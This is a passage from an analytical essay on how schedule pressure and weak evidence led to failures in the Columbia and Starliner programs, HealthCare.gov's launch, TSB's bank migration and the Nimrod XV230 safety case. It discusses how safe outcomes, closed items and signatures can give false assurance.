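The target date for launching the space station's Node 2 was realistic when managers set it in 2001. By late summer 2002, after delays, NASA would have to fly ten missions in less than 16 months to meet it. The station program was over budget, and NASA feared it would lose the support of the White House and Congress if it missed the date. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the day. In monthly briefings to NASA's administrator, more than half the slides typically covered the days of margin left before the launch.

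Managers could improve that margin by checking less, and charts from December 2002 list reduced structural inspections and less extensive testing among the steps that recovered time. Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue pressure, but the workforce described a good deal of it, and the Board agreed with the workforce. It concluded more cautiously that the date "appears to have influenced" the decision not to classify the foam loss as an anomaly.

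### When a safe flight is evidence of safety

Managers in both shuttle programs treated eroded rings and lost foam as proof that the shuttle could tolerate them, because those flights had landed safely. Past flights are legitimate evidence, and the official who counted rocket failures used them too, but the shuttle's managers counted safe landings instead of failures.

The risk from bipod foam is the probability that a piece comes off multiplied by the probability that it then destroys the orbiter. The foam loss on STS-112 should have raised managers' estimate of the first probability, while the crew's safe return gave them a slight reason to lower their estimate of the second. The flight rationale included only the safe return.

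The flight record on the slide was also weak evidence that losing bipod foam was safe. Only three of the 112 flights were known to have lost any, and only those three tested whether the orbiter could survive it. If each loss had carried a one-in-four chance of destroying the orbiter, there would still have been a 42 percent chance that all three flights ended safely. Investigators eventually found that six such losses had occurred before Columbia's last flight, and at the same risk the chance of surviving all six would have been 18 percent. Feynman compared treating past successes as evidence of safety to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

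A run of safe flights is better evidence of safety when the equipment has behaved as its designers intended. If a valve has stayed within its limits a hundred times, engineers understand the behavior they are extrapolating from. O-ring erosion varied from flight to flight and nobody knew why, so erosion on the next flight could be worse than any seen before.

### After Columbia

NASA removed the foam ramps from the bipod, added cameras and had crews inspect the heat protection in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also wanted engineers who did not answer to the shuttle program to control waivers and verify readiness for launch. NASA set up separate lines of authority for engineering and safety, so specialists who objected to a launch did not depend on the launch manager for approval.

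The reform had a visible effect in June 2006, at the readiness review for STS-121. The previous flight had shed a large piece of foam from one part of the tank, and foam on some smaller fittings elsewhere remained a concern. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety declared themselves "no-go", but the administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Neither man appealed, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the orbiter, and the shuttle flew safely.

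NASA was again flying with a known foam problem, as it had in 2002, but this time Griffin had heard the objection before he accepted the risk, and NASA had a plan in case the objection proved right. The safe landing doesn't show whether he was correct. The reforms made it harder to proceed without hearing a dissenting specialist, but didn't change who could decide to proceed.

### Starliner's three test flights

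NASA hired Boeing to develop the Starliner capsule and sell the agency flights to the space station. NASA was much less involved in the details than it had been with the shuttle.

The first test flight, in December 2019, carried no crew. The capsule's clock was wrong, so it missed the engine burn that should have put it into the correct orbit, and it used too much fuel to reach the station. A joint review by NASA and Boeing looked at three main problems, which NASA listed as two coding errors and an unexpected loss of communication with the ground. Boeing had tested the software in segments but had not run one continuous test from launch to docking. A joint test with the rocket's software had stopped when the capsule separated. Boeing's managers later acknowledged that continuing that test through the engine burn would have exposed the clock error.

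Ten thrusters also failed on that flight, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). The clock error had made them fire excessively, so the failures may have looked like a side effect of a software problem. In 2021, 13 of 24 oxidizer valves stuck shut during a countdown for the second flight. The capsule flew in May 2022 and reached the station, but three more thrusters failed, this time without a clock error.

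NASA administrator Jared Isaacman wrote to staff in February 2026 that investigators of these flights had often stopped at the direct cause, "treated it with a fix", or accepted the problem as unexplained. In some cases even the direct cause they identified was wrong. Something similar happened with the foam. A closed item showed that someone had acted on a failure, but reviewers could easily take it as proof at the next review that the failure would not return.

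### The risk NASA accepted in 2024

Tests before Starliner's 2019 flight had shown that its thrusters might get hotter than the limits to which Boeing had tested and qualified them. NASA still accepted the risk of thruster trouble on the first crewed flight. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes the investigation report that NASA released that February. The investigators found that NASA had accepted the risk without resolving the core thermal problem, "effectively mischaracterizing the severity and operational impact of the thermal risks".

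A waiver or an accepted risk is sound only if it accurately describes what could go wrong. A manager might reasonably accept the loss of one thruster among many, but heat can disable several at once, including backups, because thrusters packed close together heat up together. On June 6, 2024, as astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams approached the station, five of the capsule's thrusters dropped out. The capsule could no longer move forward toward the station, and it docked only after controllers recovered four of the thrusters.

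The review process had missed another problem for years. Starliner was supposed to be able to fire its engines to return to Earth even after two faults. SpaceQ (2026) quotes the investigators' finding that the design had lacked this protection since early development, but that nobody identified the flaw until shortly before the crewed launch. Earlier reviews therefore did not list it as an open item.

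Over the five years before that launch, the program spent 41 months, or 68 percent of the time, within six months of a planned launch date. Repeated short delays can keep a launch date close even if the work needs years. When launch is always a few months away, a nine-month redesign looks like it would cause a delay, although the program ends up waiting longer than nine months anyway. The investigators wrote that persistent closeness to launch had "dictated a restrictive risk reduction initiative" and worn people out. Isaacman wrote in his letter that there had been more than thirty scheduled launch attempts, and that witnesses believed managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched".

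### Bringing the capsule back empty

While Starliner was docked at the space station, NASA had to decide whether its crew should return in it. The mission was supposed to last 8 to 14 days. NASA extended it to 93 days while engineers studied flight data and fired thrusters on the ground, then brought the capsule back without its crew, Wilmore and Williams. Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, cited the losses of Challenger and Columbia when he announced the decision. The two astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

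Starliner landed safely that September, so the astronauts would probably have survived the trip. But a different thruster, on the crew module, failed during the descent, and according to the investigators, the failure of one more would have killed anyone on board. NASA's reason for leaving the seats empty was valid even though the capsule landed safely. Engineers could not predict how the thrusters would behave, and NASA refused to fly a crew while that was uncertain.

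The post-Columbia reforms probably don't deserve all the credit for this. The investigators interviewed 66 people and heard about yelling in meetings and optimistic data presentations that came across as lobbying. Some people felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe instead of Boeing having to prove it safe, the same reversal of the burden of proof that the Columbia investigators had condemned. One said that opposing positions felt like "pushing a rock uphill". It was also much easier for NASA to say no than it is just before a launch, because the crew was safe at the station, engineers had weeks to run tests, and another company's capsule could fetch the astronauts.

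NASA did not formally classify the flight as a mishap until February 2026, even though its costs were a hundred times the $2 million threshold for the most serious category. In his letter, Isaacman blames the delay on concern for the program's reputation. NASA made the change partly so that the event would be recorded in the databases that future programs use.

### 94 of 100 items closed

In June 2026, Kent Rominger, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, gave an update on Starliner. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) relates that he described good progress, with all 72 observations from the crewed flight and 22 of its 28 anomalies closed, or 94 of 100 items. The next flight still had no firm date because "work remains to close the final propulsion system issues". By naming this critical dependency as well as giving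 the count, Rominger made clear that closing 94 percent of the items did not make Starliner ready to fly.

In February, Aerospace America reported that the root cause of the thruster failures was still unknown. By October, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gave a physical explanation. Heat partly vaporized the oxidizer on its way to the thrusters, and seals inside the valves swelled and restricted the flow. Boeing has added thermal barriers and parts that carry heat away, and changed the software so the thrusters fire less often. In ground tests, these changes lowered thruster temperatures by about 100°F.

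NASA plans to fly Starliner without a crew in December 2026 or January 2027, and with one in 2028. The uncrewed flight will test the thermal changes, and a safe landing would be good evidence that they work. However, Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) reports that NASA and Boeing will complete the valve redesign only after that flight. The next crew will therefore depend on valves that the uncrewed flight did not test, although Boeing plans to test them extensively on the ground. NASA has not promised a date for certifying the capsule to carry people, and *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028* (Wall, 2026) quotes the agency as "uncertain" when that will happen.

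### Artemis II

In April 2026 NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II, with a heat shield design that had a known problem. On Artemis I, an uncrewed flight in 2022, the Orion capsule's heat shield had lost chunks of charred material that should have stayed attached. NASA had already built the Artemis II shield to the same design, and decided in 2024 to fly it.

The capsule had survived one flight with an unexpected fault, and NASA put people on the next one without replacing the part, which resembles the decision to keep flying with foam loss. But NASA had also investigated the cause and concluded from ground tests that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. It then changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere to avoid the conditions that had let the gas build up. At the February 2026 briefing on Starliner, officials also said that NASA owned much of the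 Artemis design and oversaw the subcontractors more directly.

The explanation was also testable. If the Artemis II shield had come back with the same damage, engineers would have known that they had misunderstood the problem, even if all four astronauts had returned healthy. After examining the data, NASA (2026) reported in October that the shield had performed as expected. One flight can't establish a low failure rate, but this one supports NASA's account of the cause. None of the shuttle's safe landings provided that kind of evidence about the O-rings or the foam.

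## Why did HealthCare.gov and TSB launch with testing unfinished?

Software managers have a better excuse than NASA for launching before testing is complete, because programmers can repair a website while people are using it, but NASA can't repair a heat shield during reentry. In October 2013 the US government opened the health insurance website HealthCare.gov without completing an end-to-end test. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system after a test that left out half the equipment. Both systems began failing almost immediately.

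### Eighteen warnings

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required every state to have a marketplace for private health insurance, and the federal government had to run one wherever a state did not. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), took on the job and hired the company CGI Federal to build the main software. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the department's watchdog, later interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors about what went wrong.

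Between July 2011 and July 2013, CMS received 18 detailed written warnings about the project. A technical adviser wrote six reports, which went to the head of the agency. The consultancy TurningPoint wrote eleven and, six months before launch, listed poor capacity planning among the top ten risks. McKinsey reviewed the project's management. But TurningPoint's reports went only to technical staff, and McKinsey's only to senior officials. The deputy chief information officer, who led the technical work at CMS, didn't know what McKinsey had found.

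CMS acted on some of the warnings, but weakly. Several advisers had said that the project needed a single leader, so in early 2013 CMS gave the role to its chief operating officer, who already had a full job. CMS never formally announced the appointment, though staff later said that "the group sort of knew". This dealt with the warning only on paper, much as NASA had responded to lost foam by repairing the tiles instead of stopping the foam from coming off.

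Starting in February 2012, CGI Federal warned CMS staff in its weekly status reports that late decisions were delaying the work. Its managers never raised this with the head of CMS, mainly because they were following the chain of command. They told the Inspector General that they regretted not raising it.

### A simple component with 105 defects

In May 2013 CMS asked CGI Federal for an early piece of the site, called Account Lite, that would let people create accounts before enrollment opened. It was due on July 1. A week later, CMS technical staff found 105 defects in it.

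This alarmed officials because Account Lite was easy compared with the rest of the site. "If they couldn't even deliver Account Lite, where were we on the build?" one of them asked later. CMS finally had outcome evidence, and it responded by cutting functions, including the Spanish-language site. In August it also raised its own staff on the project from 51 to 111, but it kept the launch date.

CMS technical staff also grew more reluctant to report problems upward. They mostly believed they would succeed in the end and were too busy to answer executives' questions.

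### Pictures instead of a demonstration

About a month before launch, CMS asked CGI Federal to demonstrate the online insurance application live to CMS leaders. CGI Federal showed them snapshots of the software instead, which one CMS technical official compared to test-driving a Ferrari by looking at pictures of one.

A picture of a screen shows that somebody has designed the screen, but not whether the page loads, saves what the applicant types, or receives the applicant's income from another agency's computer. The missing demonstration was a warning, since a contractor with working software would normally show it, but CMS leaders did not conclude that the project was in trouble.

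CGI Federal gave two successful live demonstrations in the following weeks. These were much better evidence than snapshots, but still weak evidence of readiness, because a demonstration can show that the software works for one person, and CMS needed it to work for tens of thousands at once.

### The test that CMS never completed

By August, CMS and its contractors knew they would not finish testing the site's functions before October 1. They never completed an end-to-end test either, because the parts arrived too late to put together. One contractor told the Inspector General that skipping such a test was "suicide", but the CMS technical team considered launching on time more important.

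Testing the parts separately could miss problems like the one with the login system. Another contractor, QSSI, had built that system without knowing that every visitor would have to pass through it. QSSI thought many people would use a planned "anonymous shopper" tool to look at insurance plans without an account. CMS postponed that tool shortly before launch, and CMS officials said afterward that it would have required an account anyway. QSSI could have tested its system thoroughly against the traffic it expected and never discovered the misunderstanding. An end-to-end test with realistic numbers of users would probably have exposed it.

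In the last week, the people in charge received several more signs of trouble.

| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 24 | The CMS security chief warns that the main software does not reasonably meet security requirements |
| September 26 | A limited test shows that the site can hold far fewer users than planned; CMS asks a contractor to double computing capacity in 72 hours |
| September 27 | The head of CMS signs an interim authorization to operate |
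| September 29 | Capacity has more than doubled; the login system suffers outages; the head of CMS emails the US chief technology officer that the site will be ready |
| October 1 | The site opens |

The chief information officer normally signed authorizations to operate, which lasted one to three years. HealthCare.gov's authorization lasted six months, and CMS decided it needed a more senior signature because security testing was incomplete. CMS was unusually candid about that gap in the document. It had to finish the security tests within the six months, and it did. But an official who signs an authorization also declares that the system's functions are good enough to use, and CMS had not finished testing those functions.

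The contractor met the request for more capacity by flying in equipment meant for other clients, and a CMS official reported that capacity was no longer a critical problem. But the software still was. CMS discovered after launch that for some operations the software queried the database over 100 times when one or two queries would do, and that the records were about ten times larger than they should have been. Such an operation moved at least 500 times as much data as necessary, far more than doubling the hardware could make up for.

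On October 1, 250,000 people were on HealthCare.gov at once, five times the number CMS had expected. Outages began within two hours. By the end of the day, six people had applied and chosen a plan.

### Why nobody postponed the launch

CMS leaders never formally discussed delaying HealthCare.gov. The law required insurance coverage to begin by January 1, 2014, and CMS itself had chosen the October 1 opening date in 2012. Some staff and contractors believed the law required the site to open on that date, which would have given them little reason to ask for a later one.

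That mistake was only part of the cause. The White House had publicly promised an October 1 launch, so CGI Federal didn't ask for more time. Some officials feared that a delay would help opponents in Congress repeal the Affordable Care Act. Others may have assumed that someone would postpone the launch at the last minute, as had happened when the website for Medicare Part D, the government's prescription drug program, opened three weeks late.

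Negative reports also became so common that "they lost their power to alert", the Inspector General found. If a project's status is bad every week, a manager can't tell from one more bad report whether things are getting worse. CMS managers had also seen other troubled projects recover, and one recalled the feeling that "it is always like this on major projects". Those recoveries reassured them much as safe landings reassured the shuttle's managers. They might have found it harder to get used to a count of how many test users had completed an application.

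### Measuring whether the site worked

In the first weeks after launch, each contractor monitored its own part of the system and nobody could see the whole. A member of the repair team said they often learned from CNN that the site was down. CMS bought monitoring tools, moved operations into one command center and hired QSSI to coordinate the contractors. It also began to publish the percentage of time the site was working, which rose from 42 percent in early November to over 90 percent at the end of the month.

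That figure described what users experienced, unlike the earlier counts of tasks and defects. By December 28, about 1.2 million people had chosen a plan through the site, and by the end of the first enrollment period, 5.4 million had. But although the site was up, in February 2014 the system still couldn't resolve 2.6 million of the 2.9 million cases in which an applicant's information didn't match government records.

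CMS changed its priorities for the second enrollment period, which began on November 15, 2014. In April, its managers cut about half of the functions that staff had requested. They aimed to release only functions that worked perfectly, and after October 7 they allowed code changes only to fix faults that testers found. When a new login system wasn't ready by late summer, engineers adapted the old one, and CMS introduced the new one the following February. Managers also assigned staff to look for weaknesses in particular areas and report them.

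Some tests still ran late, but the site had no system outages during the second enrollment period. The median login time fell from 18.46 seconds to 3.21 seconds. CMS had the advantage of starting from a working site, though it also had to add a complicated function for renewing existing plans.

### TSB's move in a single weekend

TSB had about 5.2 million customers and rented its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. In 2015 the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB and planned to move it to a British version of Sabadell's own platform, which a Sabadell subsidiary called SABIS would build and run. The fullest account of what followed is the *Final Notice* (2022) in which the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's two main bank regulators, explains why it fined TSB.

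TSB moved some services early, such as cash machines, and most of the rest over the weekend of April 20–22, 2018. After that weekend it had practically no way back to the Lloyds system. TSB moved almost everyone at once because a gradual move would have cost more and split customers' accounts between two systems, and because it believed Lloyds was against a gradual move.

TSB originally planned to move in November 2017. Its executives later told the board that this date had been "based on very little information" and was a "forcing mechanism" to make people work quickly. In September 2017, TSB gave up that date and publicly promised to move in the first quarter of 2018. It did not finish the new plan until almost a month later.

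Consultants had just estimated that the remaining user tests would take 33 weeks at the pace of the previous five months. If TSB cut the list to 38,848 tests, they would take 23 weeks and end in late February 2018. The new plan had 39,278 tests and scheduled nearly all of them to finish by the end of December. It assumed that programmers would fix faults faster and that testing would reveal no new ones in the business functions. In mid-December, user testing was 85 percent complete. It ended in April, and only because TSB postponed some functions until after the move.

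### What TSB had tested

| What TSB needed to know | Evidence by the board meeting on April 18 |
|---|---|
| Can the customer data move intact? | Successful rehearsals |
| Do the functions work? | User tests, except for postponed functions and a few unresolved ones |
| Do they still work after late changes to the code? | Some retesting alongside other work, but not the separate round TSB had planned |
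| Can online and mobile banking handle the load? | A successful test on one of two data centers |
| Can one data center take over from the other? | Disaster recovery tests |
| Can TSB and SABIS handle a major failure together? | No joint exercise |

TSB had rehearsed moving the data, and the data moved correctly. The worst failure came from the link between the data centers, which TSB had decided not to test under load.

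TSB had designed the two data centers to share customers. It planned to test online and mobile banking at high volume with both centers running, but it had no separate copy of the system to test on, so the test would have taken cash machines out of service for three or four hours. A review that TSB commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May found that the need to protect live services "constrained the kinds of testing that could be done", as quoted by Tech Monitor. SABIS proposed testing only one center, and TSB's IT managers agreed, reasoning that if one center could carry the load, two would carry it easily.

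That reasoning is correct about capacity, but it assumes that the two centers work properly together. After the move, a customer might log in through one center and have the next request go to the other, which had no record of the login. The app then showed a message that the session had expired. According to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*, TSB accepted that a test across both centers might have revealed the problem.

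The IT managers made this decision informally and left no record of it. Their 65-page test report included a note that the test had used "one data centre only" and a prediction that real performance would be better. A two-page summary, sent to executives at 5:19 p.m. on the day before the board meeting, did not mention any risk from testing only one data centre. The executives relied on the summary when they signed statements that their departments were ready. The board received a 972-page memo recommending the move.

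Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019) quotes a former board member as saying that, if the review was right, the decision "was kept from me and the rest of the TSB board". According to the regulator, the IT managers regarded the decision as a technical matter without risk, so they saw no reason to tell anyone. This explanation is less sinister and seems more likely.

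### What the supplier confirmed

TSB asked SABIS for reassurance that the platform would perform as agreed. On April 5, about two weeks before the move, SABIS replied that some tests were unfinished but "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". SABIS relied on subcontractors for much of the work, and it had asked the four it considered critical for confirmations only the day before it wrote to TSB. Three had replied that they were confident, and SABIS expected no problem with the fourth.

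These were predictions, and all but one of the subcontractors' confirmations also came with unfinished tasks or tests attached. SABIS didn't pass the confirmations to TSB at the time, and the board's papers didn't include the letter. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) on TSB's chief information officer quotes the one paragraph the board received instead, from his signed statement of April 17. It began by saying that SABIS "is prepared", then said that SABIS had confirmed that it "will have performed its obligations" and "will be ready", and that the confirmation "can be relied upon".

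The board was therefore told that SABIS was prepared, when a subcontractor had said only that it expected to be ready once it had finished certain tests. The tests SABIS mentioned finished on April 17, but nobody at TSB asked for an updated letter or checked whether SABIS had examined its subcontractors' claims. TSB's chief information officer had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined the bank. The regulator fined him £81,620 for relying too heavily on the confirmation and made no finding of dishonesty. Computer Weekly's *TSB neglected to assess capabilities of main IT provider* reports that the law firm's review also found that TSB had not assessed SABIS as it would have assessed an outside supplier, because both belonged to Sabadell.

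### What the board asked

TSB's board asked more questions than CMS's leaders seem to have done. In 2016 it asked for a fallback plan in case the move proved impossible. Later a member asked whether the program had kept to its own principles, and on April 10, 2018, the executives admitted that it had departed from some of them, including the separate round of retesting. The board wanted an overall judgment on whether the testing was "appropriate and reasonable", which the executives said they would give on April 18, the day of the final decision.

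On April 10, TSB's board agreed to give Lloyds formal notice, which ended TSB's right to a copy of the old system. None of the executives' twelve statements of readiness was complete that day, and the regulator found that the board did not question this. By April 18 the executives had completed eight of the twelve, but eight essential functions still had problems. The board delegated final approval to a subcommittee, on the condition that the executives fix those problems or find ways around them.

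The board also had an opinion from TSB's risk department, which supported the move but mentioned "limited coverage" of performance testing, retesting and the live trials. The minutes show no discussion of what that implied. Executives had asked the department to end its oversight of the program by April 8, partly so that it would not raise new actions that nobody had time to complete.

Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration report finds* quotes Slaughter and May's verdict that the system was "neither stable nor complete" and that the board had failed to put some "common sense challenges" to the executives. TSB (2019) disagreed with parts of the review, citing nine successful rehearsals and early moves, a trial with more than 1,600 employees, and written and spoken assurances from suppliers. It also said that the data centers were supposed to be identical. This is a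 reasonable defense of the board on the data centers, since its members could hardly question a decision they hadn't heard about. It's less convincing about April 10, when they knew the statements were missing and gave up the fallback anyway.

Up to 1.9 million customers lost access to online banking, some for weeks. The failure cost TSB £330 million in compensation, fraud losses and other expenses (Lunn, 2019, *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown*). Two regulators also fined the bank a total of £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

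### Launching in order to learn

One CMS technical official described the launch of HealthCare.gov as a test of the system. CMS planned to fix problems afterward, as it had with Medicare Part D. There is a good argument for this approach, because real users do things that testers never think of, and a delay could also have hurt people who needed insurance.

HealthCare.gov even offers some support for it. CMS had the site working for most users by December 1, a month before coverage was due to begin. The public failure also brought in outside engineers and clear leadership, which 18 earlier warnings had failed to do. If CMS had postponed the launch by two months under the same management, the site might have failed in December, leaving much less time to repair it.

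But CMS could have learned most of this from far fewer people. In October 2013 it opened the site to 36 states on the same day, and one HHS official later called launching to the whole country at once "a crazy idea". In September 2014 CMS released a new version of its insurance application first to people allowed to enroll outside the main period. Staff spent weeks watching how it worked for real applicants before the November rush, and CMS then used it for all new customers.

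Launching an imperfect system makes sense if the first group of users is small, the team can quickly see what is going wrong, users have another way to get what they need, and the team can withdraw or repair the system before the harm grows. HealthCare.gov met these conditions poorly. It had paper forms and a call center as a backup, but no central monitoring. TSB's customers could try branches and telephones when the app failed, but so many did that those broke down too, and the bank couldn't return to its old system.

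A small trial can miss problems that appear only at full scale, and it is useful only if a bad result can change what happens next. TSB's staff trial could show whether a payment went through, but not how the system would behave with millions of customers. When TSB moved cash machines and other services early, faults appeared, and SABIS was slow to fix some of them. TSB treated these problems as temporary, expecting them to pass before the main move, and didn't reassess whether SABIS was ready.

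Anyone who plans to repair a system after launch also needs evidence that the repairs will be quick. In March 2018 TSB's executives rehearsed a crisis in which online banking, telephones and branches failed together, which was close to what happened a month later. The exercise assumed the faults would be fixed within a few days. TSB had planned to include SABIS, which would have to fix them, but decided SABIS's time was better spent on other preparations.

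## How can a safety case be signed off with its hazards still open?

TSB's board had a 972-page memo but didn't learn that the load test had covered only one of two data centers. A safety case is supposed to prevent such gaps by requiring its writer to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion. In 2004, the manufacturer of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft handed over its work on the Nimrod safety case with 40 percent of the hazards still open. The customer and an independent adviser signed it off. Two years later, a fire of the kind described in one of those open hazards destroyed a Nimrod and killed all 14 people on board.

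### Claim, argument and evidence

A very small part of a safety case for a passenger elevator might look like this:

- **Claim:** The car will not fall if its cables break.
- **Argument:** Brakes on the car grip the rails as soon as it moves too fast, and they need neither the cables nor electricity.
- **Evidence:** Engineers released a fully loaded car five times, and the brakes stopped it each time.

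The test results alone would show only that a car stopped five times. The argument shows why that matters, and a skeptic can then look for holes in it, for example by asking whether the brakes would still grip if the rails were oily. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, thought that people often neglect the argument and just pile up evidence, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* from the Military Aviation Authority, Britain's regulator of military flying.

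The oily rails belong in the hazard log, a list of what could go wrong. Each entry includes a judgment of how likely and serious the hazard is, what engineers have done about it, and whether it is open or closed. Anyone who claims that all the hazards are under control is relying on this log.

*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fires on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, described a safety case as the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself" that its activities are safe. The requirement for military aircraft came in September 2002, when Nimrods had been flying for more than thirty years.

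### The loss of XV230

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 refueled from a tanker aircraft during a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew received warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. They turned toward Kandahar and began to descend, but had no way to reach the fire. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning. Shortly afterward, the pilot of another aircraft reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

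The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. Designers had created the danger in three steps, fitting the duct in about 1969, adding a cooling system that used it in about 1979, and installing permanent in-flight refueling equipment in about 1989.

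The Military Aviation Authority notes that quite possibly no part of the aircraft failed. The valve that let the fuel out and the duct that ignited it were both working as designed. Mechanics could have inspected every component without finding a fault, because the danger lay in how close together the parts were. A safety case was the best chance of finding that danger, since its writers had to consider the whole aircraft.

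### The handover

Work on the Nimrod safety case ran from 2001 to 2005 and cost about £400,000. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team did the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot duct, was both. Since the two groups overlap, between 40 and 70 percent of the hazards still needed work. For many of them, BAE offered only a vague recommendation that someone do more work.

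At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job. The Review found that the company deliberately withheld how much was still open. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The ministry's team could have found the gaps by reading BAE's reports carefully, but it didn't. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work though nobody there had read any of the reports. The ministry's team then had to judge the outstanding hazards itself. It classed H73 as "Tolerable", although the duct was still as hot and as close to the fuel as before. The Review considered the grounds for that classification plainly inadequate.

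A simple count of closed hazards would have been useful at that meeting. A figure of 60 percent is worryingly low, and the ministry might well have refused to sign if BAE had put it on a slide.

### What the writers got wrong

The Military Aviation Authority lists several statements in the safety case that did not match the aircraft.

| What the writers stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A system for detecting and suppressing fire protected the area | The area had neither detection nor suppression |
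| Crews used the hot duct only when starting the engines | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the outside of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | There were 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and about one a fortnight by 2006 |

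A fleet that flies 10,000 hours a year would have one leak a century at the rate in the safety case. Even if the writers meant that rate for each coupling separately, and each aircraft had 300 couplings, the fleet would have only about three leaks a year, a tenth of the number in 1988. (The flying hours and the number of couplings are invented for illustration.)

The statement about fire suppression was probably worse than leaving the subject out, because a reader who believed the area had a working extinguisher had less reason to ask how a fire might start.

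Crews and mechanics could have corrected most of these errors in an afternoon. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork documenting what they thought they already knew. Safe landings had similarly reassured Shuttle managers.

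The thirty-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because most of it came from before the aircraft was both aging and often refueling in flight. In 2004 the permanent refueling equipment was only about 15 years old, and the RAF had begun using the aircraft much more heavily in the late 1990s.

In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave listed a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases. Writers gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Auditors mostly checked how the case was produced, not its substance. He had found the same complaint in an earlier inquiry into a rail crash, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what people were doing on the ground.

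Kelly had described similar problems before the Review, in the January 2008 article *Are Safety Cases Working?* The Military Aviation Authority summarizes his seven traps.

| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The apologetic safety case | Engineers write it after the design is final, so they make excuses for faults instead of removing them |
| The document-centric view | The aim becomes to produce a document |
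| The approximation to the truth | Writers claim that all hazards are under control and refer readers to a hazard log that is much less tidy |
| The prescriptive safety case | Writers work through a standard clause by clause, or reuse an old structure, and miss what is peculiar to the system |
| Shelf-ware | Nobody opens the case again after its acceptance |
| Imbalance of skills | Some people know how to build the argument, but nobody knows how to challenge it |
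| The illusion of pictures | Complex colored diagrams inspire confidence in a weak argument |

The first trap was hard to avoid with the Nimrod, since nobody required a safety case until the aircraft was old. But the RAF could still have modified the aircraft, or restricted how crews used the duct or refueled in flight.

### Checks that could not find a problem

QinetiQ's signature gave no indication of whether the Nimrod was safe. In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) call this kind of failure "probative blindness", which occurs when a safety activity gives people more confidence than is justified by what it reveals about real problems. Regulators typically assume that any activity that can demonstrate safety would also reveal danger, but in cases of probative blindness that assumption is wrong.

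Suppose managers think a system has a 90 percent chance of being safe. If a careful reviewer approves 99 percent of safe systems and 20 percent of unsafe ones, this reviewer's approval should raise the managers' confidence to about 98 percent. A reviewer who signs without reading approves everything, so that signature should leave their confidence at 90 percent. If the managers mistake the second reviewer for the first, they will think the chance that the system is unsafe is about 2 percent when it is 10 percent.

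A second signature adds less protection if the second reviewer relies on the first. If two careful reviewers would each approve an unsafe system 20 percent of the time, both would approve it only 4 percent of the time when they work independently. If the second signs whatever the first has signed, the figure stays at 20 percent.

The signatures on a safety case report may mean different things. UK Government guidance distinguishes between agreeing, endorsing and authorizing. Agreeing means stating that the report fairly represents the situation "within the scope of knowledge of the signatory", so someone who has read nothing could agree to almost any report. Endorsing means asserting that the report meets the relevant policy and good practice, which someone else could check.

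Probative blindness describes QinetiQ's role better than BAE's. BAE's engineers had identified H73 and left it open, so their analysis did reveal a problem, but the company didn't draw its customer's attention to it. Rae and Alexander developed the idea from four major accidents they chose because mistaken beliefs about safety had played a part, so their study can show that the phenomenon exists but not how common it is.

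The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) that auditors often can't examine the work itself, so they examine the organization's system for controlling it. The organization then learns to produce the records that auditors want to see. Power calls such audits rituals because they can reassure everyone even if they reveal little about the quality of the work. He was writing mostly about finance and public services, but his account fits the auditors who checked how a safety case had been produced and never looked at the aircraft.

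### Disputes over the blame

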